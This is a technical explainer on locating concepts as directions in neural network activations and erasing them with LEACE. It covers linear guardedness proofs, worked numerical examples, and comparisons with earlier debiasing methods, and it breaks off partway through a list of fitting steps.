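# LEACE and low-rank concept subspaces: how concepts are located in neural network activations and erased with little damage to the rest

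## What it means to locate and erase a concept

Concept erasure techniques remove one kind of information, such as the gender of the person a text describes, from a neural network's activations while disturbing the rest as little as possible. They grew out of work on natural language processing, where researchers wanted to keep classifiers from relying on race or gender. Interpretability researchers now also use them to learn how a model uses the information it holds.

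### Activations, directions and probes

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for the input or for each token (a word or piece of a word) in it. The standard version of BERT, a 2018 Google language model used in many erasure experiments, holds 768 numbers per token. The models used in *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) hold between 768 and 5,376.

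A list of d numbers can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space, or as the vector (arrow) from the origin to that point. A direction is a vector of length one. The dot product of an activation and a direction, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results, measures how far the activation lies along that direction. Several directions span a subspace, which consists of all the points reachable by adding multiples of them. The rank of a subspace is the number of independent directions needed to span it, so a line has rank one and a plane has rank two.

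A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a linear function of the activation. For a two-way label, it takes the dot product of the activation with a learned direction, adds a constant, and predicts one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. If the probe predicts better than a constant guess on new inputs, the activations contain linearly readable information about the label.

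To see what erasing the label involves, suppose each activation has only two coordinates, x (horizontal) and y (vertical), and half the texts describe women and half men. The mean activation is (1, 0) for women and (−1, 0) for men, so the two clouds of points sit side by side, with some overlap. We can measure this separation with covariance, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. Covariance is positive when the quantities tend to rise together and zero when no linear trend connects them. If women are coded as 1 and men as 0, the label has covariance 0.5 with x and 0 with y. These two numbers form the cross-covariance matrix, which, as a vector, points along the line joining the two means.

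The obvious eraser sets x to zero and sends the point (3, 4) to (0, 4). This is an orthogonal projection because every point moves at a right angle to the vertical axis it lands on. The two means now coincide, but the eraser also removes everything else x encoded. Suppose x and y also move together for reasons that have nothing to do with gender. Say x has variance (average squared deviation) 3, y has variance 4, and their covariance is 2. Then y predicts part of x, with slope 2/4 = 0.5, and an eraser can keep that part by sending (x, y) to (0.5y, y). The point (3, 4) goes to (2, 4). Points still move horizontally, but they land on a slanted line. The projection is oblique because they don't meet that line at a right angle. Both erasers give the two groups the same mean, but the oblique one moves the points by a mean squared distance of 2, compared with 3 for the orthogonal one.

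Earlier work had assumed that orthogonal projection was the least damaging way to erase a concept. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) pointed out that erasure determines which direction must be removed, but not where the points land. Their method, least-squares concept erasure, chooses where the points land so that the activations change as little as possible.

### Concepts as directions

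All this relies on concepts lining up with directions. That idea goes back to word embeddings, tables that assign each word a fixed vector. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that "king" minus "queen" comes close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction led from female words to male ones. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces how this observation grew into the general claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space.

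Researchers have found directions for a wide range of features, including the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, political leaning, truthfulness and refusal. There are also well-supported exceptions. The days of the week lie on a circle in the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and the numbers in two-digit sums lie on a spiral in several others. The relation between a country and its capital is represented linearly, while the relation between a company and its chief executive is not, and this difference correlates with how often the pairs occur together in the training text. The strong form of the hypothesis (every feature is a direction) is therefore false, and the weak form (some are) is true but hard to derive predictions from. Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim that a feature is a direction has a definite meaning only for a stated model,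 layer, feature and dataset.

In one case, how well linear probes worked depended on how the feature was defined. Researchers trained a small model on transcripts of the board game Othello and then probed it for the state of the board. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes for whether the disc belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%, because only this second labelling matched a direction in the model's activations.

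### What counts as a concept

In this literature, a concept is defined by its labels. It is a random variable Z that has a value for every input. Gender in a collection of biographies is a Z with two values, and part of speech is a Z with a dozen or more. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) uses this definition and counts any span of directions as a candidate concept subspace, so good candidates can be distinguished from bad ones only by measurement.

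An eraser fitted to such labels removes what the labels track, which may not be what their name suggests. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tried to remove race from a network that reads tweets, but their race labels were predicted from each tweeter's location and choice of words. "Race" in that experiment therefore means something close to dialect. Open-ended concepts are difficult for a different reason, which is that a subspace fitted to some examples may not cover new ones. Naowarat and colleagues fitted a subspace for speaker identity in a speech model on recordings of 40 people, and it captured the identities of 40 other people poorly.

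Some concepts have no agreed labels. People can sort nouns from verbs, but they may not agree on which sentences are manipulative, and without labels there is no Z to compute a covariance with. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) erase concepts such as "Harry Potter" and "guns". They acknowledge that defining a concept precisely is not trivial, and use the term for a group of features, examples or words in which people can see a common property. This definition is workable but too loose for the theorems about linear erasure to apply.

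### Reasons for erasing

Fairness was the first motivation for erasing concepts. If an employer deletes the gender column from a table of applicants, other columns still predict gender. Neural networks can also learn such attributes without being trained to. Elazar and Goldberg trained a network only to predict the sentiment of tweets, using data balanced so that guessing an author's race would succeed half the time. A second classifier then predicted race from the network's activations with 64.5% accuracy.

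Erasing an attribute should keep later decisions from depending on it. Belrose and colleagues tested this on short biographies encoded by BERT, using a classifier that predicts each person's profession. Erasing gender lowered the classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the erased activations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158, so erasure reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

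The general argument behind such uses applies to any property that a developer wants to keep out of a model's behaviour, such as toxicity. A model's output cannot contain more information about Z than the activations it is computed from. If classifiers at least as powerful as the rest of the network cannot recover Z from those activations, the model cannot use Z either. A linear probe is seldom that powerful, so the model may still be able to use Z when a linear probe cannot recover it.

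Interpretability researchers use erasure for a different purpose, to test whether a model relies on the information a probe finds. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed deleting the information and measuring the effect on the model's main task. Given a sentence with no words hidden, BERT reproduced the word at a given position 94.1% of the time. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information lowered this to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so most of the loss came from which directions were removed rather than how many. A probe could also tell where phrases start with 85% accuracy, against 59% for a constant guess, but deleting that information slightly improved word prediction.

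More recently, *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) applied LEACE to models that match images with text in many languages. LEACE reduced a classifier's accuracy at identifying the text's language from at least 99% to chance, while the models' success at retrieving text for an image changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The direction that encodes the text's language therefore does not seem to be what makes these models worse in some languages.

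### Two demands that conflict

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) defines concept erasure as suppressing information about the concept Z while preserving the rest of the representation as far as possible. Each goal is easy to meet alone. Replacing every activation with the same vector removes all information about gender, along with everything else, and leaving the activations unchanged damages nothing. Information about Z that remains after erasure is called leakage, which researchers measure as the accuracy of a classifier trained on the erased activations to predict the concept. Loss of other information is called collateral damage, which researchers usually measure as lost accuracy on other concepts or on the model's own task.

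The demands conflict because concepts overlap. Avitan and colleagues attribute this to correlation in the data, as between gender and profession, and to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has dimensions, so that their directions cannot all be orthogonal. They add that nobody usually has a list of the other concepts that need protecting. This is a good reason to make the smallest possible change to the activations, as an indirect way of protecting concepts one cannot list, though even a small change can still damage an important one.

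### From gender directions to LEACE

The projection approach became prominent with *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016). They studied a 300-dimensional word embedding, trained on Google News, that completed the analogy in the title with "homemaker". They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, and found that a single direction g accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. For every word w that should be gender-neutral, such as "nurse", they then subtracted (w·g)g, the part of the vector lying along g, and rescaled the result to length one. Words like "queen" kept their gender. They were already pursuing the two goals above, to reduce bias and keep the embedding useful.

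The method worked perfectly by their own measure, since a neutral word no longer had any component along g. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested the edited vectors in other ways. It took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and sorted their edited vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 edited words predicted the bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. "Nurse" had moved away from "she", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". The hand-picked direction was a good measure of gender, but the embedding also encoded gender outside it.

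Other researchers tried to prevent a network from encoding the attribute in the first place. In adversarial removal, an encoder h turns a text x into a vector h(x), a classifier c predicts the task label y from that vector, and a second classifier, the adversary, tries to predict the protected attribute z. Training adjusts the adversary to lower its own loss L(adv(h(x)), z). At the same time it adjusts the encoder and the task classifier to lower

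L(c(h(x)), y) − L(adv(h(x)), z),

so the encoder improves by serving the task and by making the adversary fail.

When Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder this way to predict sentiment while hiding race, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, about chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture and data as the adversary, and it recovered race with 56.0% accuracy. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the figure was 59.7%, and for other combinations of task and attribute, new classifiers reached between 57% and 63%. Larger adversaries, heavier weighting and multiple adversaries all reduced the leakage, but none eliminated it. The encoder had learned to make one adversary fail at one stage of training, which is much weaker than hiding the attribute. The result also showed that the accuracy of the classifier an eraser was trained against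 is not a reliable measure of erasure.

Adversarial training also changes the model, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to study an existing one. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) combined the two approaches. Its method learns directions from labelled data, as an adversary does, but projects them out of a finished network's activations, repeating the process until linear classifiers fail. On word vectors, the accuracy of a linear gender classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%. Each round removes at least one more direction, so the damage to other information adds up. In 2023, LEACE replaced the rounds with a single formula, computed from means and covariances, that prevents every linear classifier from detecting the concept in the data it is fitted to.

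### Erasure and unlearning

Concept erasure in this sense edits a model's activations as it runs and leaves its weights, the parameters fixed in training, unchanged, so removing the eraser restores the concept. Machine unlearning aims to change the model itself. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals covered by the term: undoing the influence of particular training examples, as when a person asks for their data to be deleted, and removing a whole concept or behaviour of which the examples are only samples. The second goal resembles concept erasure, and *Revisiting the Past* (2025) classes LEACE as concept-level unlearning, but the tests for success differ. Unlearning "Harry Potter" succeeds if the model can no longer answer questions about the books, whereas erasing gender succeeds if a classifier can no longer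 predict gender from the activations. A method can pass the first test and fail the second. *Erase at the Core* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that many unlearning methods reduce accuracy on the forgotten material to nearly zero while the intermediate layers keep much of the information.

### Why start with linear methods

Several facts support considering only linear classifiers, though this may seem a large restriction. There is evidence that many concepts lie along directions, and networks themselves extract much of the information in their activations linearly. The last layer of a typical classifier is a linear map, so, as Ravfogel and colleagues noted, it cannot use gender if no linear classifier can recover gender from its inputs. Proofs are also available for the linear case. Nonlinear erasers designed around one family of functions have tended to fail against another, and Belrose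 and colleagues conjecture that no general method can block every nonlinear classifier without severely damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. They point out that, in the worst case, a network could hold the concept in encrypted form.

Erasing only what a linear classifier can use may leave the concept available to a nonlinear one. In the 2020 word-vector experiment, a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender 85.0% of the time from the same vectors on which the linear classifier had dropped to 49.3%. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they could in principle use information that a linear probe misses. Only experiments can show whether they do, and the answer may differ across models and concepts.

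## When no linear classifier can recover a concept

To prove that an eraser prevents every linear classifier from recovering a concept, including classifiers nobody has trained, we need a definition of failure that doesn't refer to any particular classifier. Linear guardedness is such a definition, and it holds exactly when the activations have the same mean in every class, which is easy to check.

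### The best constant guess

Let X be an activation of d numbers and Z its label, which takes one of k classes. Each class occurs with positive probability. It is convenient to write Z as a one-hot vector, a list of k numbers with a 1 in the position of the true class and 0 elsewhere. With three classes, the second is (0, 1, 0). A linear predictor computes one score per class,

η(x) = b + Wx,

where b is a vector of constants and W a matrix of weights. A loss L(η, z) assigns a penalty of zero or more to the scores η when the true label is z, and training looks for the b and W with the lowest expected loss. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy loss. It converts the scores into probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, and takes minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class.

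A predictor whose weights are all zero ignores the activation and outputs the same scores every time. *LEACE* defines the trivially attainable loss as the lowest expected loss such a predictor can reach. Under cross-entropy, the best constant guess gives each class a probability equal to its frequency. With two equally common classes, this loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. If one of the two makes up 80% of the data, it falls to about 0.500. The trivially attainable loss depends only on the labels, so any predictor that does better must be using information from the activations.

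### Guardedness

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives the formal definition. It measures information relative to a chosen family of predictors V, as the trivially attainable cross-entropy minus the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in V can reach from X. If the difference is less than ε, the activations are ε-guarded. In the 80% case, if the best linear predictor has a loss of 0.45, the difference is 0.05. The paper starts from mutual information but restricts the predictors to V, because mutual information is zero only when X and Z are fully independent. That is too strict for linear erasure, since a linear classifier can fail on activations that still depend on Z in some other way.

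*LEACE* generalises this to other losses. X guards Z, with respect to a family of predictors and a set of losses, if for every loss in the set X maximises

the minimum over predictors η in V of E[L(η(X′), Z)]

among all random vectors X′ (with finite means) that could take its place. Here E means the expected value. In other words, no other activations would make Z harder to predict. Linear guardedness is the case in which V contains all linear predictors and the set contains every loss that is convex in the scores. A loss is convex if its value at the average of two sets of scores never exceeds the average of its values at each. Cross-entropy and squared error are both convex. For cross-entropy alone, this definition amounts to being ε-guarded for every positive ε.

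### Five equivalent conditions

The main theoretical result of *LEACE* is that the following conditions are equivalent, so establishing any one of them establishes the rest:

1. X linearly guards Z.
2. For every convex loss, no linear predictor does better than the trivially attainable loss.
3. The mean activation in each class, E[X | Z = j], equals the overall mean E[X].
4. Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every coordinate of Z, so the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ is zero.
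5. Every linear function of X has the same average output in every class.

The first two are nearly restatements of each other. If the activations are always the zero vector, every predictor gives constant scores, so the best achievable loss is the trivially attainable one. Guarded activations are at least as hard to predict from, so their best loss is at least as high. It can't be higher, because the family includes the constant predictors. Conversely, no activations can push the best loss above the trivially attainable loss, so any that reach it are among the hardest to predict from. This argument needs neither linearity nor convexity and works for any family that includes the constant predictors.

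### Equal means are enough

Suppose every class has the same mean activation. Take any linear predictor η(x) = b + Wx and any convex loss, and consider one class j at a time. Within the class the label is fixed and only the scores vary. Jensen's inequality, which extends the definition of convexity from two points to any distribution, gives

E[L(η(X), j) | Z = j] ≥ L(E[η(X) | Z = j], j).

The average loss in the class is at least the loss at the class's average scores. Because the predictor is linear, its average scores are the scores it gives to the average activation, b + W E[X | Z = j]. By assumption that average activation is E[X] for every class, so the average scores are the same vector c = b + W E[X] whichever class we look at. Averaging over the classes gives

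E[L(η(X), Z)] ≥ E[L(c, Z)].

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that always outputs c, so it can't be lower than the trivially attainable loss. Therefore, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess.

A linear predictor can do no better than if every activation sat at the mean of its class, so it cannot tell the classes apart when their means coincide. The proof does not extend to nonlinear classifiers because it relies on the average score equaling the score of the average activation, which is generally false for a nonlinear function.

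### Equal means are necessary

Suppose a constant predictor is optimal under cross-entropy. Let p_i be the probability it gives to class i, and let Z_i be 1 if the true class is i and 0 otherwise. As the score for class i rises, the loss changes at the rate p_i − Z_i. For example, if the predictor gives the true class a probability of 0.7, the rate for that class is −0.3, so raising its score lowers the loss.

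At an optimum, no small change to b or W can lower the expected loss, so the corresponding derivatives are zero. Changing the constant b_i moves the score for class i equally for every input. Changing the weights for class i moves that score in proportion to the activation. This gives two equations:

E[p_i − Z_i] = 0 and E[(p_i − Z_i) X] = 0.

Since the predictor is constant, p_i is the same for every input and we can take it outside the expectation. The first equation then says that p_i = P(Z = i), the frequency of class i. Substituting this into the second gives

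P(Z = i) E[X] = E[Z_i X] = P(Z = i) E[X | Z = i].

The last step holds because Z_i is zero outside class i. Dividing by P(Z = i), which is positive, gives E[X] = E[X | Z = i], as required.

So if the best logistic regression (a linear predictor trained with cross-entropy) is a constant, then the means are equal, and the best linear predictor under any other convex loss is a constant too. The other losses don't need to be tested separately. *LEACE* proves that a constant best predictor implies equal means for a somewhat wider group of losses, those with bounded derivatives for which the derivative with respect to a wrong class's score is never zero and doesn't depend on which other class is correct. Some restriction is necessary because a loss that is always zero is convex, and a constant predictor is optimal under it whatever the means are.

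### From means to covariances

For one-hot labels, equal means and zero cross-covariance are the same condition. The covariance between coordinate i of the activation and coordinate j of the label is E[X_i Z_j] − E[X_i] E[Z_j]. Since Z_j is 1 in class j and 0 elsewhere, this becomes

Cov(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j) (E[X_i | Z = j] − E[X_i]).

The probability is positive, so the covariance is zero exactly when the class mean and the overall mean agree in that coordinate.

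When two classes are coded by a single label, 0 or 1, and a fraction p of the inputs are labelled 1, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the class means. In the previous section's gender example, the means were 2 apart and p was one half, so the covariance was 0.5. Because of the factor p(1 − p), the covariance can be small even when the means are far apart. If only 1% of inputs belong to one class, means that are 2 apart produce a covariance of about 0.02.

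The remaining condition, on average outputs, follows from linearity. The average of b + WX in class j is b + W E[X | Z = j], so equal class means give equal average outputs. Conversely, the function that returns X unchanged is linear, so if every linear function has the same average output in each class, the class means of X are equal. Having equal average outputs across classes is known as statistical parity, and it is why linear guardedness matters for fairness. For example, a linear scoring rule applied to activations guarded for gender gives men and women the same average score.

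### The condition on an eraser

A linear eraser replaces x with r(x) = Px + b, where P is a d-by-d matrix and b a constant shift. Adding a constant doesn't affect covariance, and multiplying X by P multiplies the cross-covariance by P, so

Cov(PX + b, Z) = P Σ_XZ.

The erased activations linearly guard Z exactly when P Σ_XZ = 0. In other words, every column of Σ_XZ must lie in the null space (or kernel) of P, which is the set of vectors that P sends to zero. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) call this the kernel constraint in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*.

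With a two-class label, every column of Σ_XZ, the cross-covariance between activations and labels, lies along the difference between the two class means. According to EleutherAI, the research group where LEACE was developed, neutralising that one direction is necessary and sufficient to stop a linear classifier from recovering the concept. With k classes, there are at most k − 1 independent directions, because the coordinates of a one-hot label sum to one, which makes the columns of Σ_XZ sum to zero.

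The condition leaves most of P undetermined. For a BERT activation of 768 numbers, P has 589,824 entries, and guarding a binary label imposes only 768 equations on them. The zero matrix satisfies these equations, though it erases the whole activation, and any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. Holstege and colleagues therefore stress that guardedness alone can't determine the eraser. Among the matrices that satisfy the condition, LEACE chooses one that keeps the change to the activations small. *LEACE* also shows that three older methods, Spectral Attribute Removal, Mean Projection and Fair PCA, guarantee linear guardedness with suitable settings, which had not been proved before.

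Later work uses the same equation for other purposes. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) studies how to steer language and image models by editing their activations. To erase a concept, it requires the new cross-covariance to be zero. To swap a concept with its opposite, it requires the new cross-covariance to be −Σ_XZ, which reverses the sign of the linear signal without weakening it. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) constructs a measure whose concept term is zero exactly when the erasure condition holds.

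### An example with four points

*LEACE* gives an example small enough to check by hand. The data consist of four equally likely points (x₁, x₂), with the label Z coded as +1 or −1. The first coordinate is independent of the label, and the second is the sum x₁ + Z. The table lists the points and the results of three edits, the last of which is not part of the original example.

| Z | Original point | Set x₂ to 0 | Set x₂ to x₁ | Project out the probe's weights |
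|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cross-covariance is the vector (0, 1). P times this vector is the second column of P, so an eraser guards Z exactly when that column is zero. Setting x₂ to 0 and setting x₂ to x₁ both meet this condition. Each leaves one point from each class at every occupied position. After x₂ is set to 0, a predictor c + wx₁ has an expected squared loss of 1 + c² + w², so any non-zero w makes it worse than always guessing zero. The two erasers differ only in how far they move the points. The mean squared distance is 2 when x₂ is set to 0 and 1 when it is set to x₁.

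Before erasure, a linear probe can predict the label perfectly as x₂ − x₁. Its weight vector is (−1, 1), which is not the direction of the difference between the class means. Projecting out the probe's direction does not erase the concept, as the last column shows. The class means become (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and a new linear probe reaches a squared loss of 0.8, compared with 1 for the best constant prediction. Projecting out the new probe's direction as well would send all four points to the origin, losing all other information. The repeated projections in *Null It Out* have this drawback. Erasure requires removing the direction in which the class means differ, and a probe's weights can differ from that direction because the best prediction also takes account of correlations between coordinates.

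### What the guarantee covers

The theorems apply to whichever distribution supplies the means and covariances. In practice these come from a finite sample, because nobody knows the true values for all possible inputs. Picking a row at random from the sample defines a distribution, so the guarantee is exact for the rows used to fit the eraser. New rows will have slightly different means, so some linear leakage can return. Ravfogel and colleagues define a separate, empirical version of guardedness for finite datasets and leave its precise bounds to future work.

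A common test of erasure trains a classifier on the same data used to fit the eraser. The example code that accompanies EleutherAI's erasure library does this with 2,048 synthetic points and a logistic regression, which learns nothing. Apart from rounding, this result holds by construction, so, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out, it is no evidence about leakage on new data.

The guarantee also covers only linear functions applied to the whole population. A nonlinear classifier may still recover the concept, and so may a linear one trained only on a subgroup, such as the nurses in a set of biographies. A second classifier can sometimes recover it from a linear classifier's decisions, because choosing the highest of several scores is nonlinear.

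The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy. Suppose each activation is a single number, four women have the values −1, −1, −1 and 3, and four men have 1, 1, 1 and −3. Both groups have a mean of zero, so the numbers linearly guard gender and the best logistic regression is a constant. But the rule "positive means male" is right for six of the eight people. The proof requires a convex loss, and accuracy isn't one because it jumps as a score crosses the threshold. Training with a convex loss won't find this rule. The example also shows the limits of statistical parity, because men and women have the same average value, but three quarters of the men and only one quarter of the women are above zero.

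A linear rule can't be perfectly accurate on guarded activations, because it would give one class positive scores and the other negative scores, and guarding makes the average scores equal. But it can still be very accurate. If 99 women are at −1 and one is at 99, while 99 men are at 1 and one is at −99, both averages are zero, yet a threshold at zero classifies 99% of people correctly. This example depends on outliers, but a threshold can also beat chance when the classes have equal means and different spreads.

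Ravfogel and colleagues therefore define an accuracy-based version of guardedness, in which the best classifier in the family is less than ε more accurate than a constant guess. If the two classes are equally common, this version guarantees that for any linear classifier, whatever its task, the share of people who get a "yes" differs between the classes by at most 2ε. In the example with eight people, the best linear rule is 0.25 more accurate than a constant guess and the shares differ by 0.5, so the limit can't be tightened.

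Researchers often report leakage as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, with ties counting as half. AUROC measures ranking and isn't a convex loss either. In the same example, a man has a higher value than a woman in 9 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.56 even though the means are equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that, unlike an arbitrary linear score, a probe fitted to the optimum with a strictly convex loss such as logistic loss gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC on the fitting data is exactly 0.5.

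Finally, some concepts are quantities, such as a person's age, and have no classes whose means can be compared. The condition P Σ_XZ = 0 still applies to them, but *LEACE* claims the guarantee only for squared loss, where a standard result in linear regression is that the best slope is zero exactly when the covariance is zero. Under other convex losses, a linear predictor can sometimes beat the best constant even when the covariance is zero. Suppose X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, Z is equally likely to be −1, −1 or 2 when X is 1, and the signs of Z are reversed when X is −1. The covariance is zero because Z averages zero in both cases. But under absolute error, predicting −X, the median of Z given X, gives an average loss of 1, while the best constant guess gives 1.33.

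## Fitting the LEACE eraser

Infinitely many matrices satisfy the erasure condition P Σ_XZ = 0, and LEACE selects the one that changes the activations least. It solves the problem

minimise E[‖PX + b − X‖²] over all P and b, subject to Cov(PX + b, Z) = 0,

where ‖v‖² is the squared length of a vector v. *LEACE* gives the solution in closed form, so fitting takes a few matrix operations and no training:

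r(x) = x − W⁺ P_{WΣ_XZ} W (x − E[X]).

### Whiten, project, unwhiten

Σ_XX is the d-by-d covariance matrix of the activations. W is its inverse square root, so W² is the inverse of Σ_XX. Multiplying centred activations by W whitens them, so that each coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated. W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, undoes the whitening. It equals the ordinary inverse unless the data have no variance in some direction, in which case both W and W⁺ send that direction to zero. P_{WΣ_XZ} is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the columns of WΣ_XZ, the cross-covariance in whitened coordinates.

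The eraser subtracts the mean from x and whitens the result. It then projects the whitened vector onto the concept directions, multiplies the projection by W⁺ to return it to the original units, and subtracts it from x.

After whitening, all directions have the same variance, so the least disruptive way to remove one is to drop straight down onto the directions at right angles to it. *Measurement-Gated Provenance Attenuation for Frozen EEG Representations* (2026), which removes information about the source of brain-wave recordings, derives this for two classes. If v is the difference between the whitened class means, the matrix closest to the identity that sends v to zero is I − vvᵀ/‖v‖². (Closeness here means the sum of squared differences between entries.)

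The previous section's four-point example shows the steps in numbers. X₁ and Z are independent, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and X₂ = X₁ + Z. The means are zero, X₁ has variance 1, X₂ has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Writing matrices row by row,

Σ_XX = [[1, 1], [1, 2]], Σ_XZ = (0, 1), W = [[3, −1], [−1, 2]] / √5.

The concept direction in whitened coordinates is WΣ_XZ = (−1, 2)/√5, which has length one. The two middle columns of the table omit the common factor 1/√5.

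| Z | Original | Whitened | Projected | Unwhitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 2) | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (3, −1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−3, 1) | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, −3) | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The original points form a slanted parallelogram, and whitening turns it into a square. LEACE then moves each point a distance of 1 along one side of the square, to that side's midpoint. In the original coordinates, this replaces (X₁, X₂) with (X₁, X₁). The second coordinate changes by Z, so the mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for the orthogonal projection to (X₁, 0).

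### Why the oblique projection is better

For a concept with two classes, Σ_XZ is a single column. Calling it σ, and writing Σ for Σ_XX (assumed invertible), the LEACE matrix becomes

P = I − σσᵀΣ⁻¹ / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ).

The eraser therefore moves x along σ, the direction of the difference between the class means. The distance depends on the score σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[X]). Up to scale, Σ⁻¹σ is the weight vector of a linear probe fitted by least squares. In the example, that probe is x₂ − x₁, and its weights point in a different direction from σ.

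LEACE changes the activation less because it keeps the part along σ that can be predicted linearly from directions orthogonal to σ. The class means are equal along those directions, so a linear prediction from them carries no linear information about the concept. In the example, the best linear prediction of X₂ from X₁ is X₁ itself, so X₁ ends up in both coordinates.

The mean squared change is ‖σ‖²/(σᵀΣ⁻¹σ) for LEACE and σᵀΣσ/‖σ‖² for the orthogonal projection. The second is always at least as large. They are equal only when Σσ is a multiple of σ, meaning that the class difference lies along a principal axis of the data, which is uncorrelated with every perpendicular direction. White data always meet this condition, and Gaintseva and colleagues prove that their steering method, when used to erase a concept, coincides with LEACE if the activations have mean zero and identity covariance.

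The smaller change helps when the model using the activations isn't retrained, as with the later layers of a finished network, whose weights were trained on activations like the original ones. A linear model trained afresh could use (X₁, X₁) and (X₁, 0) equally well, since both contain the same information. More generally, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that projections that send the same directions to zero give identical predictions once an unregularised linear model has been refitted to its optimum.

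### Why one map is best under every norm

Squared length treats all directions alike, but a network's later layers may be far more sensitive to some than to others. A more general measure of the size of a change v is vᵀMv, where M is any symmetric matrix for which this quantity is never negative. Choosing M means choosing a set of perpendicular directions and how much a change along each one counts. The same LEACE eraser is optimal for every choice of M.

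To prove this, start with the constant b. For any P, the best b leaves the mean activation where it was, since moving the mean adds to the change without affecting any covariance. So we can take X to have mean zero and concentrate on D = I − P, the matrix that produces what the eraser subtracts. The condition P Σ_XZ = 0 becomes

D Σ_XZ = Σ_XZ.

The subtracted part DX must have the same covariance with the label as the activation X. The aim is to make the covariance matrix of DX, which is D Σ_XX Dᵀ, as small as possible.

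Assume that Σ_XX is invertible, and write D = FW. Since whitened data have the identity as their covariance matrix, the covariance of the change is simply FFᵀ. Let A = WΣ_XZ, so that the condition reads FA = Σ_XZ, and let Q = AA⁺ be the orthogonal projection onto the columns of A. Any F splits into two parts:

F = FQ + F(I − Q).

The condition fixes FQ completely, because FQ = FAA⁺ = Σ_XZ A⁺. It places no restriction at all on F(I − Q), because (I − Q)A = 0. The two parts act on perpendicular directions, so their cross terms vanish and

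FFᵀ = (FQ)(FQ)ᵀ + [F(I − Q)][F(I − Q)]ᵀ.

The last term cannot reduce the mean squared change in any direction, so setting F(I − Q) to zero minimises the change in every direction at once. This leaves F = Σ_XZ A⁺ = W⁻¹AA⁺ = W⁻¹Q, so D = W⁻¹QW, which is the matrix in the LEACE formula.

The same map minimises the average of vᵀMv for every choice of M. That average is a weighted sum of the mean squared changes along M's perpendicular directions, with no negative weights, so a map that minimises every one of those changes also minimises the sum. LEACE can therefore be fitted without knowing which directions matter to the rest of the network. It may not do the least possible damage to the network's output, however, because later layers respond nonlinearly and vᵀMv only approximates their sensitivity.

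### The fitting procedure

EleutherAI's library implements the method with two classes, `LeaceFitter`, which accumulates the statistics, and `LeaceEraser`, which stores the finished map. Most of the possible mistakes occur before or after the formula is applied.

1. Collect labelled activations from the layer where the eraser will act, on inputs like those it will meet. Three or more classes need one-hot labels. Suppose someone codes nouns, verbs and adjectives as 0, 1 and 2 in one column, the three are equally common, and their means along some direction are 0, 5 and 0. The covariance between that direction and the code is zero, so the eraser leaves it alone, although verbs stand out clearly. The order of the data can matter too. The debiasing library DetoxAI fits LEACE to the first 15,000 activations by default, which would be a poor sample if the data were sorted by class.

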